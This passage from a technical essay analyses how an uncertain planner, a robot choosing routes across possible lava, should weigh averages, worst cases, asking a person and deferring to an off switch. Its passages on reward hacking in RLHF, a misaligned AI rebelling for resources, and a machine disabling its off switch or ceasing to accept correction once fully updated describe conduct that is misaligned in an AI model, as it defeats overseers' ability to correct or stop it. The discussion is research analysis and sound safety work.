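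Suppose there are 20 candidates for the valuable class, each at a level of 10, and half of them are real, so the valuable part averages 100. If two of ten candidates for the necessary class are real, losing one cuts that average to 80. If one of ten candidates for the disastrous class is real, letting one fall to −5 lowers the average by 0.1 × e⁵, or about 15, and letting it fall to −10 lowers it by about 2,200. A planner that maximizes the average therefore trades valuable variables freely against each other, gives up a possible necessity only for a large gain, and almost never lets a possibly disastrous variable fall far.

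The formula does not protect necessities absolutely. Giving up one candidate raises the average if it increases the valuable part by more than 25%, despite a one-in-five chance of losing everything valuable. Someone who finds that reckless probably does not value the x's linearly, and the formula should reflect this.

### Why the class matters more than the count

Miscounting the real variables does limited harm. Suppose two of the ten disastrous candidates are real and the machine assumes one. The true penalty is 0.2e^(−z), which equals 0.1e^(−(z − 0.69)), because ln 2 is 0.69. Halving the count has the same effect as misreading the variable by 0.69, and a tenfold error has the same effect as misreading it by 2.3.

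Suppose two of the ten candidate necessities are real, but the machine thinks only one is. It might give up one candidate for a 15% gain in the valuable part, because it expects 115 × 0.9 = 103.5, compared with 100 for leaving things alone. The correct expectation is 115 × 0.8 = 92, a loss of 8.

Putting a variable in the wrong class can do far more damage than getting a count wrong. If a disastrous variable is missing from its class, the machine may push it to −10 for a trivial gain elsewhere, and the true loss is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the machine treats a necessity as merely valuable, it will trade that necessity away for a slightly larger sum, and the valuable part falls from 100 to 0. In both cases the machine has the wrong shape for the variable, so the error grows as it optimizes harder. A wrong count changes only a multiplier, although a count of zero has the same effect as leaving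 the class empty.

A designer who is unsure which class a variable belongs to can put it in more than one. To keep a battery's temperature between 0 and 40 degrees, she could add both the temperature and 40 minus the temperature to the disastrous class. Armstrong concedes that the mixture does not help with a variable missing from every class.

### Concave values and added caution

An objective can be concave because the designer's values are concave, or because someone made it concave to add a safety margin. The formulas are the same in both cases, but the reasons for choosing a particular curve are different.

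If Alice's utility has a = 2, Rob's detour is the better choice by her own standards. Someone can estimate her utility curve by asking her to choose between gambles, as with the late arrival and the wreck. If her utility is linear and the software uses a = 2 anyway, every detour loses her 2 points on average. Like an insurance premium, that loss is worth accepting if there is more than about a 0.2% chance of a −1,000 disaster that the prior missed.

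A margin of this kind accounts only for uncertainty already in the prior. If the prior assigns lava a value of −1 with certainty, the certainty equivalent is −1 for every value of a. Added concavity helps against a disaster missing from the prior only if the prior also gives that terrain a wide spread of values. That seems plausible for terrain the software classifies as new, but false for the burial ground, which it records as ordinary grass.

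Language-model training offers some evidence that flattening a reward can protect against errors in it. Developers often train a model on scores from a second model that predicts people's preferences. With enough training, the scores may keep rising while the answers get worse. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, reduced this problem by lowering a ceiling on the score. They also tried passing the score through an S-shaped curve, which rises fastest when an answer scores the same as a reference answer, then levels off. On one benchmark, where the starting model's win rate is 50% by definition, training on the raw score lowered the win rate to 0.1%, while training with the S-shaped curve raised it to 70.8%.

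Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to more stable training, and the effect was smaller with an algorithm that lacks the component they think large rewards destabilize. The result therefore only indirectly supports concavity as a response to uncertainty. The S-shaped curve is also flat at the bottom, so while it protects against inflated scores, it can remove protection against disasters. If Rob used it with the long route as the reference, that route would score 0.5. Under the skewed prior, the short route would score 0.99 × 0.88, or about 0.87, so he would cross.

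Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a concave objective purely for safety. The concern is an AI system whose goals differ from its developers' and which might rebel to gain resources. The proposal is to train AI systems to value their own resources with exponential utility, so that such a system would prefer a modest payment. With a = 0.01 per dollar, suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning unlimited wealth, and the system believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. The promise has to be large enough that

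0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds for x of about $394. A system with linear utility would demand more than half the universe. The small payment works because the utility has an upper bound, so the size of the prize hardly matters. It does not work if the system thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than the promise is to be kept.

Forethought accepts that these preferences may look silly to people. They are meant to apply to the system's own resources, and its pay can encourage a different attitude to the user's money. Hedge funds similarly design bonuses so that cautious traders take risks with the fund's capital. Without this separation, users get caution they don't want, as Alice does when she has linear values and Rob has a curved objective.

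More curvature can make a system less safe. For example, a system might choose between a promised payment, which gives it a 51% chance of $394, and stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success. It prefers the promised payment at a = 0.01, but prefers to steal when a is above about 0.07.

The right curvature also depends on the size of the stakes. Dhoot and colleagues trained language models to follow exponential utility with a = 0.01 per dollar. One of their test questions offers two gambles. The first has a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and an 86% chance of gaining $28,000. The second has a 22% chance of the same loss and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. The target answer is the first gamble, but an agent with this utility would pay about $69,800 to avoid either one. The same agent would value a coin flip for $100 at only $12 below its expected value. When the stakes are a thousand times larger,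 its choices depend almost entirely on the worst outcome.

Training can also fail to produce the intended curve. In tests that changed the format of the questions, Dhoot and colleagues' best versions of two models chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time. But one of the others was too cautious on every question about gambles near the point of indifference, where the answer depends on the exact curvature.

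## Irreversible losses and the chance to ask first

The argument for acting on the average also assumes that Rob can't learn anything more before he chooses a route, but often he can. He may be able to call Alice, and she may know what she thinks of lava even though she forgot to write it down.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the increase in expected utility from learning the truth before choosing:

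value of information = E[max(short, long)] − max(E[short], E[long])

Here "short" and "long" are the scores of the two routes. In the first term, Rob learns what lava is worth and then takes the better route. In the second, he takes the route with the better average. The difference is never negative, because he can always ignore the answer.

Let U = w_lava + 3, which is how much better it is to cross than to go round. The formula then becomes

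value of information = min{E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]}

The first amount is the average gain from crossing when crossing is right, and the second is the average loss from crossing when it is wrong. An uninformed planner gives up the smaller of the two.

Under the skewed prior (1% at −1,000, the rest at −1), Rob goes around the lava if he can't ask. An answer saves him a needless detour in the 99% of cases where lava is harmless, so it is worth 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. It doesn't make him safer, because he would have avoided the lava anyway.

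Under the symmetric prior, which adds a 1% chance that lava is worth 998, Rob crosses if he can't ask. An answer changes his route only when lava is worth −1,000, and then the long route saves him 997 points. The answer is therefore worth 0.01 × 997 = 9.97 points, all from avoiding the disaster. The possible windfall makes him willing to cross uninformed, but it adds nothing directly to the answer's value because he would have collected it without asking.

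The spread of the prior didn't affect Rob's route, but it does affect how much an answer is worth to him. If lava is certain to be worth −1, an answer is worth nothing. If lava is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6, an answer is worth 1.5, and if it is equally likely to be worth 99 or −101, an answer is worth 49. So an ordinary expected-utility planner that can ask becomes more careful as its uncertainty grows, without any penalty for variance.

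Partial answers are worth less than perfect ones. With a one-in-1,000 chance that a surface is disastrous, a perfect answer is worth about 1.0. The thermal sensor from the earlier example, which detects half of the disastrous surfaces, is worth about 0.48.

### Waiting before an irreversible act

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, showed that when waiting is the only way to get an answer, as it sometimes is, this can be a reason to postpone an irreversible act even if its average payoff is positive. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the argument using the example of a piece of land that its owner can develop in either of two periods. Development is permanent, and the owner will learn its future benefits before the second period.

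If she develops the land now, she can't change her mind later. Preserving it lets her decide later with full knowledge, so the future part of her payoff is E[max(preserve, develop)]. An analyst who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages computes max(E[preserve], E[develop]) instead, which is never higher and is usually lower. Fisher admits that using averages this way "may seem irrational" but notes that generations of cost-benefit analysts have done it, himself included. The difference between the two values, called the quasi-option value, is the value of information for someone who has kept the choice open. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, so the benefits can be plain sums of money.

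In a numerical example from Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), an investment costs 1 and returns either 2 or nothing, with equal probability. Investing now gains nothing on average. An investor who waits one period and learns the outcome invests only in the good case. Her average gain is 0.5δ, where δ is the factor by which she discounts the next period. If δ is 0.9, waiting is worth 0.45.

If the good outcome returns 4 instead, investing now gains 1 on average and waiting gains 1.5δ. She should wait only if δ exceeds 2/3, so the prospect of learning doesn't always justify delay. At δ = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35. Of this, 0.9 is what she would gain by investing a period late without learning anything, and 0.45 comes from learning. Someone who compared only the 0.45 with the gain of 1 from investing now would wrongly invest at once.

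*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves that the effect holds for any utility function when the act is all-or-nothing. Better information later can raise the value of waiting but cannot lower it, and it doesn't change the value of committing now. Rob's decision about a single lava cell is all-or-nothing.

The result is weaker when the choice is how much to do rather than whether to act. In Epstein's model of saving, wealth that a person consumes today is gone, yet the prospect of earlier information does not always make her consume less. Information lets her use her savings better, so she may need to save less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Rob's choice of how much battery to use before he knows the road ahead is more like this saving problem than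 like the lava crossing.

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply that such failures are rarer than the literature suggests. They argue that several conditions others had treated as necessary for the effect are only sufficient, and they treat the two genuine exceptions they discuss as special cases.

In all these models, information arrives by itself. If Rob can learn about lava only by driving on it, the chance to learn can give him a reason to do so. Under the skewed prior, crossing once scores an average of 7.99 points less than taking the detour, so he would not cross if he had only one trip to make. But he has a 99% chance of finding the lava harmless and saving 2 points on every later trip, an average gain of 1.98 points per trip. With five or more trips still to come, a planner that maximizes expected utility tries the lava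 once as an experiment.

Rob does better to ask Alice than to experiment if asking loses him less than 9.97, the expected loss from a disastrous experiment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that takes this approach, asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations and gradually needing less help. According to the paper, nearly all of learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error.

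### Letting a person decide

Asking a question is useful only if Rob is willing to act on the answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has a reason to let a person overrule it. The paper notes that a planner can replace the distribution over rewards with its mean only if it cannot learn more about the reward, and that a person reaching for the off switch is evidence about the reward.

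The robot in their game has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the act and wait while she decides whether to allow it. The act is worth U to her. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. If she allows the act exactly when U is positive, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

Δ = min{E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]}

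which is the value of information again. If "off" means taking the long route, Rob gains 1.98 by letting Alice decide under the skewed prior and 9.97 under the symmetric one. The gain is positive unless he is already certain whether crossing is better, so he defers even when he is 99% sure that the lava is harmless.

This depends on her decision being related to U. If she presses the switch at random, so that the act goes ahead with probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U], which is never more than the value of the better of the other two options, acting and switching off.

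Real people fall somewhere in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows the act with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/b))

where a larger b means a less reliable person. (The paper calls this number β, but in inverse reward design a larger β means a more reliable designer.) If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

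Here π′ measures how steeply the chance of permission rises with U, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's sensitivity to what is at stake. The second is how much utility the corrections would lose if they were random. A robot that is nearly certain and has an unreliable overseer should therefore act on its own. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

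The value of deferring also depends on which mistakes the person makes. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with the same probability ε whatever the stakes. Under the skewed prior, Rob's gain from deferring is 1.98 − 11.95ε, so he should stop deferring once she is wrong more than about 17% of the time. Under the symmetric prior, the gain is 9.97 − 21.94ε, so he should defer until her error rate reaches about 45%. He can accept fewer errors under the skewed prior because going round is already a safe choice, and a mistaken permission would expose him to the disaster.

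In the paper's model, by contrast, large mistakes are much rarer than small ones. With b = 10, Alice would refuse permission for about 45% of harmless cells but would almost never approve a disastrous one, and under the skewed prior Rob would still gain about 1.1 by deferring. That model suits a person who can recognise a disaster, but someone who has never heard of lava might approve crossing it.

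Making the robot as uncertain as possible is no solution. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Exaggerating its uncertainty gave it more reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the person first tells the robot some of her preferences. In their example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot infers a distribution over her utility functions before it proposes a recipe. She makes random errors in her comparisons, most often when two options are almost equally good. They again find that a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility, and they show that she has no reason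 to lie to it.

### Choosing the question

A machine that can ask several questions has to decide which to ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* describes a program that shops for flights. Alice writes it a reward function that penalizes high prices and stopovers, but she forgets to penalize overnight flights because the program never picked one in training. The program then asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so the program learns that she dislikes flying overnight. Her original reward function could not reveal this, since it showed only which flight she considered best.

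The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first term is high when the program can't predict Alice's answer. The second subtracts the noise in her answers, which would keep them partly unpredictable even if the program had a correct description of what she wanted. The best questions are therefore ones Alice can answer easily but whose answers are hard for the program to predict. In some, she picks from a short list of reward functions, and in others she sets the weights of one or a few features while the rest stay fixed.

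In one of the experiments' two domains, the program chose among 100 flights described by 20 features. In the other, it moved around a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects and had to approach the hot ones and avoid the cold. Each run had 20 questions, and the program was then scored on 100 new environments by how much reward it lost compared with the best possible behaviour.

Small, randomly chosen questions led to better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Actively chosen questions did substantially better than random ones. A quick method that built each question one option at a time did as well as a search through 10,000 random questions. Questions about simple linear rewards were also enough for the program to learn rewards with hundreds of interactions between features. When the program wrongly assumed the true reward was linear,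 it ended up with little uncertainty but still performed badly.

These results come from simulated designers, whose answers followed the same model of human error that the program assumed. They show that the inference works when that model is right, but not how well real designers would answer.

Information gain also differs from the value of information because it ignores what is at stake. Suppose Rob can ask either whether lava is disastrous, which has an entropy of only 0.08 bits under the skewed prior, or whether a painted line is worth 1 or 2, which has an entropy of 1 bit at even odds. Information gain ranks the paint question higher, even though Rob would drive over the line either way. The lava question is worth 1.98 points. A planner meant to avoid rare disasters should choose questions by their effect on its decisions.

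### When questions run out

Questions take up Alice's time, so Rob should ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. Suppose asking loses 0.5 points, and crossing an unfamiliar surface loses 1,000 points with probability p and 1 point otherwise. A detour loses 2 points more than crossing a safe surface. Rob then asks if p is between about 0.05% and 75%. Above that range he takes the detour without asking, and below it he crosses without asking. For this kind of prior, an answer is never worth more than 2 points, because Rob can always avoid the disaster by taking the detour.

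A single plausible candidate that strongly opposes a plan isn't always enough to make the machine ask, because the objection counts only in proportion to the candidate's probability. If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000, asking is worth about 0.1, which is less than the 0.5 Rob would lose by asking. He therefore drives across without asking, because the average favors it.

The value of asking is calculated from the prior, so it can be wrong when the prior is wrong. Under the uniform prior from −9 to 9 used in the experiments in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, an answer about lava would be worth 1 point on the two-route map. If lava is actually worth −1,000, the answer would save 997 points, but Rob would not ask if asking meant losing 2 points. If the prior gives probability 1 to lava being harmless, Rob has no reason to ask at all.

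Asking Alice may not settle the matter, even if it takes no time or effort. She may not know what lava would do to Rob, or may have no view about it. Her answers can also be too coarse. Benavoli and colleagues point out that comparisons between options reveal only their order, so a person who ranks dirt above grass and grass above lava might consider lava slightly worse than grass or a thousand times worse. Choices between gambles could reveal the difference, but only if the person can judge the gambles.

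Once no available answer can distinguish between the remaining candidates, asking has no value and the original result applies again, so Rob crosses the lava under the symmetric prior. Waiting helps only if Alice is likely to learn something in the meantime that is worth the delay.

A machine's reason to defer to people disappears in the same way, which Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that is uncertain about its goal may accept correction because people's reactions are evidence about that goal. Once it has taken in all the evidence it expects to get from them, it has no further use for their corrections. If it is still uncertain, it maximizes the average over the goals that remain possible.

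Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself. If Rob has already inferred everything Alice could tell him about lava and she still objects to the crossing, her objection does not change his estimate and gives him no reason to stop.

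## Planning for the worst case instead of the average

When Rob can't ask anyone else and the prior for lava is symmetric, an expected-utility planner sends him across it. A designer who wants to keep him off the lava without changing the prior or the rewards has to change the rule that turns them into a plan. The usual replacements give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, and the crudest ranks plans only by their worst possible outcome.

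### The lowest score in a sample

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a set of candidate weights w₁, …, w_N at random from the posterior and had the robot pick the route with the highest minimum score:

best route = argmax over routes of min over i of wᵢ·φ(route)

On the two-route map, the long route scores −7 under every candidate. The short route scores −4 plus the lowest value of lava in the sample. If any draw puts lava at −1,000, the short route scores −1,004 and Rob takes the long route. If none does, the short route scores −5 and he crosses the lava. The possibility that lava is worth +998 makes practically no difference, so he behaves the same way under the symmetric prior as under the skewed one.

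What he does therefore depends on the luck of the draw. A disaster with probability p turns up at least once in N draws with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

A disaster with a 1% probability has a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 50 draws and a 95% chance in a sample of 300. If a thousand robots run the same software and each makes its own 50 draws, about 395 will go round the lava and 605 will cross it. A robot that draws a fresh sample whenever it replans will often set off towards the lava and then turn back, because the disaster has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in four samples of 50.

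Drawing more candidates makes the rule more reliable but also more cautious, so the number of draws determines how much risk Rob takes. A one-in-10,000 disaster has a 3% chance of appearing in 300 draws and a 95% chance in 30,000. An averaging planner would accept that risk, because the break-even probability for a loss of 1,000 is about 0.2%. As the number of draws grows, the sampled minimum approaches the worst case the prior allows, and Rob would then refuse to cross however improbable the disaster was.

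The minimum can also be taken separately at each step of the route:

best route = argmax over routes of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t. This changes nothing on the two-route map, because only one cell is uncertain. Now suppose a route crosses both lava and ice, and each has an independent 1% chance of being worth −1,000. A sample of 300 draws probably includes one with disastrous lava and another with disastrous ice, but there is only a 3% chance that any draw in the sample has both. The route-wide minimum therefore usually scores the two cells at −1,001, hardly worse than lava alone. The step-by-step minimum scores them at −2,000.

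The drawback is that the step-by-step version can give a route a lower value than any candidate does. Suppose one of the two terrains is worth 4 and the other −6, but Rob doesn't know which is which. Crossing both is worth −2 under either candidate, yet the step-by-step minimum is −12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still found the step-by-step version substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. They suspect this is because the route-wide version needs a single draw that captures the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

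### Rules between the average and the minimum

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst α share of cases. Under the skewed prior, the worst 5% of cases for lava consist of the 1% at −1,000 and another 4% at −1:

(0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.04 × (−1)) / 0.05 = −200.8

The short route scores −204.8, and Rob goes round. With α at 100% the measure is the ordinary mean, and with α at 1% or less it is the minimum. Unlike the sampled minimum, it accounts for how likely the disaster is. If the disaster has probability p, no greater than α, lava scores −1 − 999p/α. Setting α to 5% therefore has the same effect as multiplying the probability of disaster by 20, and Rob goes round once p exceeds about 0.01%. A program that estimates the measure from 50 draws can still miss the disaster, but more draws bring its estimate closer to a fixed value instead of making the program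 steadily more cautious.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends another intermediate rule in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For two outcomes, this is

worst + r(probability of the better outcome) × (better − worst)

The rule is expected utility when r(p) = p. If r(p) = p² instead, the short route scores about −24.9 under the skewed prior (−1,004 + 0.99² × 999).

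Setting r(p) = p^N gives exactly the average value of the lowest of N independent draws, because if one draw reaches a given level with probability p, all N reach it with probability p^N. A planner with r(p) = p², for example, values each route as if it would always get the worse of two independent tries.

The table shows how each rule scores the short route. The long route scores −7 under all of them.

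| Rule | Skewed prior | Symmetric prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −14.99, goes round | −5, crosses |
| Minimum of a sample that includes the disaster | −1,004, goes round | −1,004, goes round |
| Mean of the worst 5% | −204.8, goes round | −204.8, goes round |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | −24.9, goes round | −24.8, goes round |

The rules disagree only about the symmetric prior. There, a slight change from r(p) = p to r(p) = p^1.04 is enough to make Rob go round.

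A concave utility function would also make him go round, but by changing what the outcomes are worth. Buchak keeps the utilities the same and changes the weight each outcome gets. She holds that how much someone values an outcome is separate from how much they care about avoiding a gamble's worse outcomes, so a rational person can be cautious about utility itself. *alternatives to expected value theory*, an online reference entry, lists her proposal alongside prospect theory and regret theory, and notes that people use some of these theories more often to describe choices than to recommend them.

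### Why a minimum needs a baseline

Adding a constant to every score under one candidate reward can change which option a planner chooses if it compares options by their minimum score, even though every option's average shifts by the same amount.

Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6. At worst, the short route is worth −10 and the long route −7, so a worst-case planner takes the long route. Now suppose the programmer records features relative to the short route. The short route's features are then all zero, and the long route has three more cells of dirt and one fewer of lava, so it is worth −3 − w_lava, which is −7 or 3. At worst, the short route is now worth 0 and the long route −7, so the planner takes the short route across the lava.

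Planning for the average avoids this problem because shifting all features by a vector φ₀ adds the same amount, E[w]·φ₀, to the expected score of every route. The short route is therefore 2 points ahead in both versions. But under candidate i the shift adds wᵢ·φ₀, which differs between candidates, so it can change which candidate is the worst case. In their appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in general, when worst-case planning chooses between two actions, it picks the one whose features are set to zero unless the other is better under every candidate. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so the programmer's choice of zero point can decide the route.

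The same thing can happen without changing the encoding. Suppose the target is worth 10 if lava is worth 4, and 30 if lava is worth −6. The short route is then worth 10 or 20, and the long route 3 or 23. The short route has the higher minimum, so Rob crosses the lava. He would have gone around it if the target had been worth 10 in both cases, even though both routes end there. Training can't determine the target's value if every route on the training map also ends there.

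A worst-case planner therefore has to measure rewards against a baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- *The initial state.* Every candidate gives the starting state a score of 0. The robot then tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly about everything else.
- *The training behaviour.* The baseline is the average feature counts that the proxy produces on the training map, so the robot falls back on behaviour resembling what it did there.
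- *The other available routes.* From each candidate's scores, the planner subtracts cᵢ = log Σ exp(wᵢ·φ), where the sum runs over all routes. The result is the logarithm of the probability that a noisy planner with that reward would choose the route.

In the example with the uncertain target, Rob's choice depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the initial state, the scores don't change and he crosses. If it is a training run that covered six cells of dirt and reached the target, the target cancels out. The short route then scores 2 + w_lava, which is −4 at worst, and the long route scores −1, so he goes round. The target also cancels with the third baseline, but this one penalizes a route for being much worse than the alternatives. The long route scores about −7 at worst, when lava is good, and the short route about −3, when lava is bad, so he crosses. If lava might be worth −1,000,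 he would go round.

In the preliminary comparison, the training baseline did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, and they expect the right choice of baseline to vary with the situation. So a designer who plans for the worst case to avoid relying on exact probabilities must instead judge which outcome counts as neutral.

### Ellsberg's urns and sets of priors

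Economists and philosophers have defended a version of worst-case planning as a rational response to missing information, rather than just an engineering shortcut. Their defense starts from an example by Daniel Ellsberg (1961).

One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A person wins $100 by drawing a ball of a named colour. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour is named. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits those preferences. Preferring the first urn for red implies that the probability of drawing red from the second is below one half, and preferring it for black implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to one. Such people dislike ambiguity, meaning that they prefer known probabilities to unknown ones.

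Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, explain the pattern with a decision-maker who has a set C of priors instead of one. She values an act f at its lowest expected utility over the set:

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

If C contains every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7, and utility is measured in dollars, either bet on the second urn is worth 30 and either bet on the first is worth 50.

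This rule takes the minimum over averages, so it can be much less cautious than taking the minimum over candidate rewards. Suppose the only unknown in Rob's software is the probability that lava is worth −1,000. If that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1%, the short route's lowest expected score is −14.99 and he goes round. If the range is only 0 to 0.1%, the lowest is about −6 and he crosses.

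The rule also handles the symmetric prior sensibly. Rob crosses under that prior only because the windfall and the disaster cancel, and nobody has evidence that their chances are equal. If each chance could be anything from 0 to 1%, the set of priors includes one in which the disaster is possible and the windfall isn't, so Rob goes round. A designer still has to choose the set, and with a wide enough set Rob would never cross anything new.

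Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy a set of axioms exactly when that person chooses by this rule. One axiom weakens independence, so that mixing two acts with the same third act must preserve their order only if the third act has the same result in every state. Another, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either.

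The urn shows why the full independence axiom must be dropped. A bet on red from the second urn and a bet on black are each worth 30. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the toss is worth 50, but independence would require it to be worth 30 as well. Someone who finds the toss reassuring has a reason to reject the axiom, because the toss removes her dependence on the urn's unknown contents. Mixing a bet with a guaranteed payoff provides no such hedge.

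### Plans that come undone

Giving up independence causes a problem when decisions come in sequence. Suppose Rob ranks plans by their mean score in the worst 5% of cases. Lava has a 0.05% chance of being worth −1,000 and is otherwise worth −1. Each morning Rob makes a plan for the day. Alice sends him out on 5% of days, and on the others he stays in the shed and scores 0.

In the morning, the worst 5% of cases are exactly the days with a trip. Over all those trips, the short route averages about −5.5 and the long route −7, so he plans to cross. Once Alice sends him out, the worst 5% of cases are the worst 5% of trips, in which the short route averages −14.99, so he goes round instead, even though he has learned nothing about lava. An expected-utility planner compares −5.5 with −7 both times and crosses.

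This can lead to a needless loss. In the morning, Rob would give up 1 point to have a gate closed across the long route, since −6.5 is better than −7. Once the trip begins, he would give up another point to have the gate opened again. He ends up with −9, when he could have taken the long route and scored −7.

Buchak's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, singles out a proof by Peter Hammond that agents who don't maximize expected utility are either inconsistent over time or not consequentialist. Rob could avoid the inconsistency by sticking to the morning's plan. But he would then be crossing the lava because of days in the shed that can no longer happen, which a consequentialist would ignore. According to the entry, defenders of rival theories reply either that the argument doesn't apply to their rule or that its conclusion is acceptable.

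This problem doesn't affect a robot that makes one plan and carries it out. But most robots replan at every step, so they can waste effort reversing their own decisions, and a person who understands their planning rule could exploit them.

### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use a minimum to prove a bound on the chance that a machine causes a kind of disaster nobody described to it. No one has proved such a bound using an average.

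The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It is uncertain about the world, including which rewards will follow which actions, so it considers a countable list of world models. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from the agent's action and everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a probability for each model and updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule.

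A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent ranks the models by posterior probability and adds them to a set, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds β. It then finds the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest worst-case expected future reward across this set.

If only two models remain, one with 99% probability in which lava is harmless and one with 1% probability in which it is disastrous, an agent with β = 0.95 keeps only the first model and crosses the lava. With β = 0.995, it keeps both and goes around. Which models it keeps doesn't depend on chance, as it would if the agent sampled them at random. But at β = 0.95, this "pessimistic" agent is less cautious than a planner that averages over models, which would go around the lava under the skewed prior.

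An agent this wary of novelty might never learn anything useful, so it can let a mentor, such as a person, make a decision. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls towards zero.

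Their main theorem concerns any event E that a program could recognise from the history of actions, observations and rewards within a set budget of time and memory. Let w(μ) be the prior probability of the true world model μ. Then the probability that the agent is ever the one to cause E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

The constant c_E comes from a second model, μ_E, which is identical to the true environment μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. c_E is the prior probability of μ_E divided by w(μ), so the denominator, c_E w(μ), is the prior probability of μ_E.

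The proof has three steps:

1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them and the ratio of their probabilities stays at c_E.
2. If β is greater than 1 minus the current probability of μ_E, the other models cannot add up to β without it, so the agent's set must include it. Any policy that causes E at once then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.
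3. The truth could lose probability through a run of misleading observations, and μ_E would lose it in proportion. But the chance that the truth ever falls to 1/c of its prior probability is at most 1/c, which gives the bound.

Step 1 is also why lava kept its prior average value. An averaging planner takes the mean of the remaining possibilities, while Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps the bad possibility in its set and avoids it.

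A useful bound can require extreme pessimism. If μ_E has a prior probability of 0.1%, β = 0.95 gives a bound of 50, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Getting the bound down to 1% requires β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, then using the resulting posterior as a new prior with more weight on the truth.

The theorem also covers only one event at a time. Almost everything an agent does is unprecedented under some description, so no β below 1 could rule out every new event at once. If the prior favours simple models, an event that takes a long program to recognise will have a small c_E, and ruling it out will require a higher β. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent probably won't pick up a pot of gold unless the mentor does.

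Still, the agent does more than copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives a reward of one half. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

The proof assumes realizability for both the world and the mentor's policy. Cohen and Hutter can make the assumption about the world fairly harmless by listing every model that a computer could approximate, but this makes the agent's calculations impractical. They present no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, and their performance results describe only the long run. Still, the list is much broader than a set of terrain weights. It includes models of disasters that no designer thought of, as long as the agent's history reveals when they happen. The old burial ground under the grass would remain unprotected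 if Rob could not sense any sign of it.

### Building the reason into the average

Armstrong argues that whatever makes a minimum attractive is better used to improve the average. He tests this on the mixture of valuable, necessary and disastrous variables described earlier, comparing the average with the minimum over all the ways of choosing the real variables.

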